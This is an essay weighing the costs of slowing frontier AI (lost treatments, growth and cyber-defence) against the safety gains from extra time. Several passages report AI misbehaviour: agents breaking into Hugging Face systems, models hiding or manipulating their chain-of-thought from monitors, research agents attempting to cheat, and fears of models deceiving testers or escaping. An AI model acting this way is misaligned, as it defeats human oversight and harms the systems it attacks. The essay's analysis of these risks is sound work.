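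Defenders of frontier AI laws usually argue that the laws exempt small firms. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The amended RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold. The EU presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Companies that can pay for training runs this large can usually afford the required paperwork.

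Small companies are more likely to lose their exemptions where a law bases its threshold only on computing power. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies will be able to train models above a fixed threshold, so lawmakers will have to keep raising it or accept that it covers more firms. A threshold also doesn't help small companies that build products on someone else's frontier model. A three-person security start-up has no duties under SB 53, but it still has to wait when a developer gives its best hacking model to 150 chosen organisations first.

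## What is lost when AI arrives later

Delaying AI also delays whatever good it would have done. Patients wait longer for new treatments, incomes rise later, and the people who protect against hackers and epidemics wait longer for better tools. These losses are harder to see than an accident because the people who suffer them seldom know what they missed.

### Deaths that earlier AI might prevent

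In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing, so he treats waiting as a danger too. The danger is greatest for people who are already old or ill, because they may die before superintelligence arrives.

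At that rate, about 31 million people die in six months. Most of them would have died even if AI had arrived on time, so a six-month delay would cause fewer deaths than that. The death toll of the delay is the number of people who die during it, multiplied by the share of deaths that AI would prevent once its treatments were in full use.

The total loss is the same even if the treatments spread slowly. Suppose a new drug saves 100 people in its first year, 200 in its second and 300 in every later year. If it arrives a year late, it saves 100 fewer people in each of the first three years. The loss is 300 lives, as many as the drug saves in one year at full effect.

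Suppose a new generation of models leads to treatments that eventually prevent 1% of all deaths. If those treatments arrive six months late, about 310,000 people die who would otherwise have lived longer. The table shows how the figure changes with the assumptions.

| Share of deaths the treatments would prevent | Treatments arrive 30 days late | Treatments arrive six months late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,100 | 31,000 |
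| 1% | 51,000 | 310,000 |
| 10% | 510,000 | 3.1 million |

These are delays to treatments, which may be much shorter than the delay to the AI model itself. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. If laboratories used the wait to test drugs that earlier models had helped design, a six-month delay to a frontier model might delay treatments by only a month. The people counted in the table would also die eventually even with the treatments, so each loses between a few weeks and several decades of life.

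Even so, a 30-day delay to treatments that prevent 1% of deaths would cause more deaths than American road crashes do in a year. The 10% row will seem plausible to anyone who agrees with Amodei that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but Amodei still wants to slow frontier AI development because he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

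The medical benefits measured so far are much smaller. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the best evidence comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. For the other half, AI decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas.

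Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Fewer cancers appeared between screenings with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The published results don't show whether fewer women died.

In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, a country that screens a million women a year and adopts the system a year late would miss roughly 1,000 more cancers at that year's screening. Doctors would find many of them later, and earlier detection would save only some of the patients, so the loss would be serious but far smaller than 1% of all deaths.

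### Income that arrives late

So far, AI has raised American output mainly by increasing demand, through data centre construction and a stock market boom that encourages people to spend. The economist Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs debatable and not large. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also found small effects on productivity so far.

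The main benefit lost in a slowdown would be higher productivity, because nothing else would replace a technology that lets people produce more with the same effort. A cut in spending on data centres would matter less, because interest rates would probably fall and other investment, such as housing, would replace part of it.

Forecasts of how much AI will add to productivity vary widely. The Congressional Budget Office expects AI to raise productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, collected forecasts from economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected growth of 2.5% a year, compared with a standard medium-run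 forecast of 2.0%. Experts expected about 4% if AI progressed rapidly.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest 4–5% annual growth as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and note that 4.7% would double incomes in 15 years. They think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely because too many conditions would have to hold at once. For example, AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what it produced.

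The income lost to a one-year delay depends on how much AI adds to growth each year. If AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year for ten years, an economy that starts a year late is 0.1% poorer in each of those years than it would have been, and catches up when the boost ends. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) puts federal spending at $7.4 trillion, or 23.3% of GDP, which implies an American GDP of about $32 trillion. The table applies the same method to higher forecasts.

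| AI's addition to growth | Basis for the assumption | Income lost each year | Lost over ten years | Lost per household each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | Congressional Budget Office | $32 billion | $320 billion | $240 |
| 0.5 points | Median forecast of 2.5%, against 2.0% | $160 billion | $1.6 trillion | $1,200 |
| 2.5 points | Moll and Imas's 4–5%, against 2.0% | $800 billion | $8 trillion | $6,000 |

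These sums assume 134 million households and ignore compounding. They also attribute all growth above 2.0% to AI, which probably overstates its contribution. But GDP leaves out some of what people gain from AI, such as free advice they would once have paid for or gone without.

A year's delay would cost far more under an extreme forecast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by economists writing for Anthropic, models three possible paths to 2030. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI makes the economy larger than it would otherwise be by 1.6% in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32% in the extreme one. Growth in the extreme scenario reaches more than seven times its current pace, so a year's delay would eventually cost more than a tenth of GDP. But unemployment in that scenario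 also rises to nearly 12%, and a delay would let the workers who lose their jobs keep them for another year.

The Chicago working paper found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. A better forecast of how fast AI will improve therefore wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

### Weaker defences against hackers and epidemics

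AI can also protect people from attacks and disease, so delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in important software, many of which would have stayed open for another six months if Anthropic had finished the model six months later. Some attacks don't need a frontier model, so slowing frontier development can leave defenders weaker without stopping those attacks, especially if rival developers don't slow down.

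But a delay also keeps the new model from attackers. Whether defenders gain or lose depends mostly on who gets the model first and how quickly defenders can fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Defenders benefit most when a company trains the model, gives it to them early and makes everyone else wait, as Anthropic did for nine weeks. Delaying training keeps the model from defenders too. A company worried about cyberattacks therefore has a stronger reason to delay general release than to delay development, provided it can keep the model secure in the meantime.

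The benefit of better protection against epidemics is harder to estimate, because in most years there is no major epidemic to stop. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a pandemic that would kill 20 million people, and that better AI would help prevent a quarter of those deaths. A one-year delay would then lead to 100,000 additional deaths on average, though in 49 years out of 50 it would lead to none.

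AI could save less time in an epidemic than its speed in the laboratory suggests. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of the time in between. A model that designed vaccines faster would have saved a few days at most, while one that predicted side effects or ran factories better might have saved months.

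More capable models could also help someone start an epidemic. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could help counter new biological weapons. But if death rates change sharply around the time AI reaches human-level general ability, he thinks they are more likely to rise than fall, partly because specialised AI systems could enable more people to make such weapons.

### New models and unused old ones

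Slowing the development of frontier models does little immediate harm to organisations that have barely begun to use existing ones. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, although use is growing fast. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Korinek says that even an AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact "if nobody uses it."

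Slowing AI development delays a benefit only when the benefit depends on a new model being ready. Suppose a hospital needs three years to buy an AI system, test it and train its staff. If the next model comes out six months late during that time, patients lose nothing until the hospital is ready to replace the first system. The Swedish trial of breast screening began enrolling women in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, using a system built to read mammograms, and its full results came out in January 2026. A pause in training frontier models would not have delayed those results, because the time was spent collecting evidence.

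Scientific research is different because a mathematician or biologist can use a new model the day it comes out. Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. Earlier models could not have solved it, however widely people had used them. Delaying frontier models therefore probably does the most harm in science, although a discovery still has to go through trials or manufacturing before it helps anyone.

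Nobody has measured how the expected gains divide between new models and wider use of existing ones. In the table's middle forecast, for example, a one-year delay to all of AI's effects costs $160 billion a year. If three-quarters of the gain came from wider use of existing models, delaying that use would account for $120 billion of the cost and delaying new models for $40 billion. Most proposals for pacing AI would slow only the development of new models.

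That split would not hold for the highest forecasts, which depend on models far better than today's. Newer models can also be cheaper and more reliable, so delaying them may slow adoption as well. People who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years therefore have good reason to worry about a delay. Those who expect it to add 0.1 percentage points to growth have little reason to, and more reason to ask why so many firms aren't using the AI they can already buy.

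### The comparison with drug approval

Drug regulators have faced a similar choice for decades. If an official approves a dangerous drug, its victims appear on the news, but patients who die waiting for a delayed good drug don't know what would have saved them, and neither do their families. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argue that this difference makes the agency too cautious. An official who had to approve AI models would face the same temptation to delay.

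In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and it later made further reforms. The median review fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, according to Abiri, while the number of approvals rose. Abiri uses this to argue that well-run oversight need not be slow. The drop also suggests how much harm slow reviews used to do. A drug that prevents 5,000 deaths a year saves about 7,000 more lives if it gets through review 16.7 months sooner.

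Abiri reports that Chinese regulators held up Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months, but approved most leading Chinese models within weeks once the paperwork had become standard. The first companies to go through a new approval system may wait the longest.

Caution has also saved people. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. In countries where doctors prescribed it, women who took it during pregnancy gave birth to more than 10,000 babies with severe malformations. Most American families escaped this because Kelsey delayed the drug's approval.

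The comparison between drugs and AI is weakest on measuring benefits. Clinical trials let researchers estimate how many patients with one disease a drug will help, so people can later work out how much harm a delay caused. A general-purpose model may help with thousands of tasks, and no trial can show in advance how many lives it will save. An official considering a delay would have to weigh benefits and harms that are both speculative.

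A dangerous drug mainly hurts the people who take it, and regulators can withdraw it. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would hurt people who had never used AI, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have copied it. These risks justify more caution about models with such abilities than about most drugs, but they don't justify a long review for an AI system that reads mammograms, because doctors can switch it off if it performs badly.

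### Whether safeguards speed up adoption

Supporters of safeguards reply that people adopt a technology faster when they trust it. Patients take unfamiliar drugs partly because a regulator has checked them. If the same is true of AI, people could benefit from a model years sooner because of a safeguard that delayed its release by a month.

In Gallup's 2025 survey, 31% of American adults trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 46% of people who used it. Vigers and Lall describe low trust and low use as linked. But people may trust AI because they have used it and found it helpful, in which case getting more people to try it would raise trust. Younger or more technically minded people may also be more inclined both to use AI and to trust it. The survey doesn't show that a safety test would persuade anyone to start using AI. To find out, researchers could offer the same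 AI tool to randomly chosen groups and tell only some of them that an independent body has tested it.

Finance offers somewhat better evidence that supervision can help new products. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority lets firms try out products under its supervision in a "regulatory sandbox". Abiri reports that the sandbox cut authorisation time by 40% and that firms in it raised 15% more funding. Firms have to apply, so the better ones may have been more likely to take part, and funding reflects investors' confidence, not customers' use. As a counterexample, Abiri cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis. It raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and many small banks stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines.

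Aviation better supports the idea that safety encourages adoption. In the 1920s, American aviation companies asked for federal safety rules because they thought the public would not fly without them. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 brought in licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft, and passenger numbers then grew quickly. Better aeroplanes and government airmail contracts also contributed to this growth.

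Later accidents show how much a manufacturer can lose by putting an unsafe aircraft into service. The British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in 1952, more than six years before Boeing's 707. The authorities grounded it in 1954 after a series of crashes. A redesigned Comet began flying across the Atlantic in October 1958, the same month as the 707, which went on to sell far better. Sixty years later, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, and American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, almost certainly longer than it would have taken to fix its flight-control software before launch.

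Nuclear power is the usual example of a whole technology set back by accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation, but it turned many Americans against reactors and led to stricter rules. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan took all its reactors offline by May 2012, and Germany closed its last three in 2023.

The accidents were only part of the reason nuclear power declined. American utilities had already begun to cancel reactors before Three Mile Island, because construction was getting more expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The stricter rules that followed the accident raised costs further. Where coal plants ran in place of reactors, their smoke killed people, and counts of nuclear victims don't include those deaths. Opponents of AI regulation can therefore also cite this history.

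Some safeguards would have put little burden on the nuclear industry. Eighteen months before a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there noticed in time, but nobody passed a clear warning to the crew in Pennsylvania. A good system for sharing near-miss reports might have prevented the accident without delaying any reactors. For AI, this example is a stronger argument for incident reporting and outside inspection than for a long wait before each launch.

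An AI accident could also cost more than a delay. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents like those that broke into Hugging Face could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be comparable to a year's lost income under the highest forecast in the table, even before counting the cost of any restrictions that governments imposed afterwards. Moll and Imas list the absence of destructive cyber incidents among the conditions for growth above 10%.

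But the argument about trust is weaker for AI than for aeroplanes or reactors. Use of AI is growing rapidly even though most Americans distrust it. A nervous traveller in 1926 could take the train, and a country that gave up reactors could burn coal. A company whose competitors use AI may feel it has no alternative, and its staff may use AI whether or not they trust it.

The risks of an AI model also often fall on people who don't use it. An airline passenger has a personal reason to care about the aircraft's safety, but someone who uses a model to write letters gains nothing directly from its protections against bioweapons. Those protections may be worth having, but they probably won't attract many customers. Safeguards are more likely to speed up adoption in hospitals and banks, where the organisation that buys an AI system is held responsible for the system's mistakes.

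## What extra time does for safety

Delaying AI only postpones its dangers unless people use the time to reduce them. Researchers could align AI systems better and build better tests for dangerous behaviour. Software companies could repair security flaws, and health agencies could prepare for epidemics. Legislators and voters could decide what they want AI companies to do.

A delay also does little good if safety work slows down along with everything else. The benefit depends on how much of that work people finish before models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A company that stopped all its research for a year, including safety research, would restart with the same problems it had when it stopped.

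### Why a delay might achieve more now than in 2023

Amodei writes that the question about a pause was always what anyone would do with the extra time, and he thinks nobody had a good answer in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so researchers had little misbehaviour to study. He compares slowing down at that point to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do all of these things, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment.

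The comparison with bacteria may be too harsh. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, became the basis of early AI assistants, and developers worked it out on models weaker than those of 2023. But researchers can now study failures they could previously only imagine, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reached a similar conclusion in *An Alien Mind*, published six days before Amodei's essay. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers establish shared safety bars, and says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when it needs to. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has already slowed some reinforcement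 learning to improve safety, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

Pachocki worries most about whether a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in new situations. During the Hugging Face break-in, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but attacked computer systems in ways that violated the values OpenAI had taught them in other settings. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of when such values carry over to new situations. Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI, so for now they have to rely on testing and monitoring.

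### How fast alignment research moves

Some alignment work can go very quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described an experiment in which Claude models worked as researchers on ten failures in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained the small model, tested it and tried again. A monitoring agent read every method before Claude ran it, partly to stop Claude from copying its own behaviour into the small model.

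Anthropic measured how much each method closed the "safety gap", the distance between the model's starting score and a perfect one. A model that improves from 60 to 90 out of 100 has closed 75% of its gap. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, without harming the general abilities Anthropic checked. They also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models more than four times larger.

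On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their methods after seeing the results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in a single run. Claude's best method outperformed the best human proposal by only 20%, so that proposal did far better than the average human one.

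In a test closer to its real work, Anthropic then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

That improves on an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which AI agents looked for ways to use a weak model to train a stronger one. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the stronger model's potential for about $18,000, while two human researchers had recovered 23%. The gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the best method on a production model.

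Companies could fix the ten failures in weeks, but they would still need an extra year for the rest of alignment. The ten are narrow, and some other failures are so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This may be the most important gap, because Pachocki warns that a model trained hard enough on difficult goals can learn to adjust its apparently well-meaning reasoning to fit them. Anthropic's monitor found 39 attempts to cheat in about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' research, so the agents need supervision too.

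Automated research makes an extra year more valuable, because AI agents can do much more safety work in that time. But agents that are good at alignment research will probably also be good at making models more capable. If both kinds of research became ten times faster, safety would be no further ahead relative to capabilities. Slowing down helps most if it limits capabilities research while agents continue working on alignment.

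Meanwhile, one of the main ways of checking on models is to monitor their written reasoning (the chain of thought), and Pachocki says OpenAI's tests show that this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that training gives the models no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki hopes to improve the method, partly by combining it with monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, but he would have to do so while each new generation of models makes the problem harder.

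### Better tests

Without good tests, companies can't tell how much safer their models have become. Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model behave better or only taught it to pass the tests.

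Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which seldom contain enough detail to copy what works. Publishing the evidence would also let scientists outside the industry judge whether the investigators had done their job well.

METR's own reviews show that safety methods still need a lot of work. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their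 review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they checked the company's argument and not the models themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

If models are safe mainly because they are weak, they become less safe as they improve. Slower progress would keep them safe for longer even if safety researchers achieved nothing, but it would only postpone the danger. To reduce the risk permanently, developers need safeguards that also work on models capable of causing a catastrophe.

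METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for the review, and METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Existing tests also become too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. To build a harder test, evaluators have to find longer tasks and time skilled people doing them. If the longest tasks that models can handle take a person 16 hours today and double in length every four months, they will take 128 hours in a year, or more than three working weeks. Evaluators can time many people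 at once, but each person will still need more than three weeks to finish.

### Repairing software and preparing for epidemics

Extra time can also reduce the damage a dangerous model could do. Pachocki writes that there is a "narrow window" for using the best available models to secure critical systems. He expects AI agents to be able to break into all but the most secure infrastructure.

An AI model that finds thousands of software flaws within weeks can leave maintainers with a long backlog of repairs. For example, they might have fixed 200 of 5,000 flaws, or 4%. Attackers never exploit most software flaws, so the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but nobody can be sure in advance which flaws they will exploit.

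Whether a delay would clear the backlog depends on how fast new flaws turn up. Maintainers fixing 400 a month would finish in about a year if nobody found any more, but the backlog would never shrink if AI found another 400 every month. Existing models could help write repairs during a delay, but someone has to check that each repair doesn't break anything else, and users then have to install it.

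Pachocki thinks the need to build defences against other AI systems is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. A smarter model might protect computer networks in real time, which a list of repairs can't do. But he warns against using this need as "an excuse for recklessness". For flaws that AI has already found, having more people to check and install repairs would probably help more than a new model.

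Preparing for epidemics takes longer. Governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation in public buildings, monitor sewage for new viruses and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. A rule on DNA orders could take effect within months, but refitting thousands of buildings takes years. A six-month delay would achieve little unless this work was already under way, and no delay would help without money to pay for the work.

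### Time for law and public debate

Amodei compares AI to the hobbits and politics to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. The EU AI Act shows how slow legislation can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original draft had not covered. At the current rate, the length of tasks that models can handle would grow about 500-fold in three years, roughly the time the Act took to become law.

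OpenAI has also said that the world should be able to slow frontier development "so societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Once a government has a working regulator and clear rules, they can keep reducing risk after the delay ends.

But legislators won't necessarily use the extra time. In *Pacing consensus* (2026), the writer Robin Sloan says alignment has "absolutely no political red meat" because it is so abstract. If companies slow down voluntarily and nothing goes wrong for a year, Congress may even feel less pressure to pass a law.

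### Objections to waiting

Some people oppose slowing down because they think humanity is very unlikely to lose control of AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* asks them what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds about the danger. Other critics accept the danger but doubt that waiting would reduce it.

One objection is that safety researchers need frontier models to study. Pachocki says that progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely tied to progress in AI generally. For example, nobody could monitor a model's written reasoning until models had learned to reason in writing. A pause before then would have left researchers without one of their best tools. Amodei replies that researchers still have a great deal to learn from today's models, so they wouldn't run out of things to study in a year or two. A ten-year pause would be harder to defend,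 because researchers might spend most of it on methods that don't work on later systems. The objection hardly applies to pacing, since new models would keep arriving.

Another objection is that companies might waste a pause on paperwork, or on planning larger training runs for when it ends. OpenAI used its two pauses in 2026 well because it had specific weaknesses to repair. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues for keeping restrictions narrow and tying them to specific, measurable risks, which would also give developers a clear task to finish. This approach works better for hacking than for loss of control, which nobody knows how to measure reliably. Companies could waste time just as easily under pacing. In either case, a regulator could ask developers to show how they had used the time before letting them move on.

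According to the "overhang" objection, computing power and ideas pile up during a pause and cause a sudden jump when it ends. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) lists a hardware overhang among the factors that could increase the risk from AI. Suppose the largest training runs normally use four times as much computing power each year, and better methods make each unit of computing power three times as effective. Training would then become 12 times as powerful each year. After a one-year pause, a company could make that 12-fold jump in one step, without any intermediate models that could reveal new dangers. If it caught up completely, the pause would not have delayed later models.

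A company probably wouldn't catch up completely after a pause. Pachocki says important new methods tend to come from access to a lot of computing power, so researchers who couldn't do large training runs would probably make fewer discoveries. Companies might also buy fewer chips during a long pause, although they would still need many to serve their customers. Governments could reduce the jump further by lifting the pause in stages, with tests between them.

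Pacing can create as large an overhang as a shorter pause. In the example, a company that spends two years at half speed ends up one year behind where it could have been. The gap between the training it does and the training it could do is 12-fold, the same as after a one-year pause. Pacing has the advantage that researchers see a series of new models along the way and can correct problems as they appear. But if a government suddenly dropped the limit after two years, the possible jump would be as large as after the one-year pause.

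A slower company might also lose talented staff to less careful developers. This is a stronger objection to a pause than to pacing, because researchers who want to train large models would have little to do during a pause but would still have new models to work on under pacing. If a limit applied to every developer in a country, researchers couldn't avoid it by joining a domestic competitor, though they could still go abroad.

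Going too fast can also drive people away. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argues that even more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. Those who had recently left included its head of safety systems and a former leader of its safety teams. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices. The people who would leave during a pause may not be those who care most about safety, so a company that slows down could gain safety researchers and still lose some of its best engineers.

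### When a delay helps most

Each additional year of delay may reduce risk by less than the one before, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20% and each year of safety work removes 30% of the risk that remains. The first year lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, the second by 4.2 and the fifth by 1.4. People would still lose a year of AI's benefits each time, so at some point waiting another year would no longer be worthwhile.

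McAleese describes two things that could offset diminishing returns to alignment research. More people may take it up, and their work becomes more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because they can experiment on systems more like it. In 2022 he guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out the diminishing returns. He put the risk from superintelligence at 50% if someone had built it that year, and thought each year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. Formal models of how long to wait depend heavily on this rate.

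At McAleese's rate, the extra two years Amodei wants would reduce a 50% risk only to 48%. Amodei's case therefore depends on alignment research now moving much faster than McAleese expected. Anthropic's August study gives some reason to think it is, but the study measured ten known failures in mostly small models, not the risk of losing control of a superintelligent model.

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks a year or two is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI sped up the research. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough. Two years could greatly reduce a risk without making it very small, so these views overlap a little with Amodei’s. But Amodei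 also believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, so he and his critics disagree about how hard the problem is.

A delay of a given length can also have very different effects depending on which work has to wait. Amodei proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how much later two milestones would arrive if such waits applied throughout the period when AI was speeding up its own development.

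| Wait before a new model can help with AI research | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

By contrast, Lifland estimates that delaying a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's other research would continue during the delay. A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows that research, and does so again with every new model. These estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

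A delay probably does the most good when models are capable enough to show dangerous behaviour and help with research, but people can still read much of their reasoning and recover from their failures. Current models seem to fit that description. Amodei thinks a delay in 2023 would have left researchers with models too weak to learn from. Delaying too late would mean studying models that may be able to deceive their testers or escape.

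Developers could instead save most of their delay for later, when AI agents will be better at alignment research. This makes sense if a company or country can delay for only a few months in total. But they would have to recognise the right moment to stop. Cotra writes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI's ability to improve itself could increase suddenly. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but he too wants to start slowing down now.

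## How much safety is worth paying for

When American regulators decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value preventing one expected death at about $10 million. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. They estimate it mostly from how much money people accept for taking small risks, such as the extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for work that is expected to kill one of them each year, together they value one life at $10 million.

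The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied this figure to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 20 years away, people could spread the cost over those years, and removing the whole risk would be worth about 5% of GDP a year. Nobody knows how to do that, so a sensible budget also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

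### A rule for spending on safety

Jones imagines a typical person with income y, who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. If humanity survives, the rest of the person's life is worth V. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible, where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

Another dollar for safety costs u′(c), the satisfaction that the dollar would otherwise have brought. It gains −δ′(x) × V, the fall in the risk multiplied by the value of the life at stake. The person should keep spending until the two are equal:

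u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c) × c leaves x/c on the left. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, x/c equals s/(1 − s), and the rule becomes:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life relative to yearly consumption

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's example uses 0.01, so 1% more spending would cut a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The average American consumes $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the effectiveness, the risk and the years of consumption gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. In his January 2025 draft, Jones called it "likely optimal" to spend at least that share. By March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

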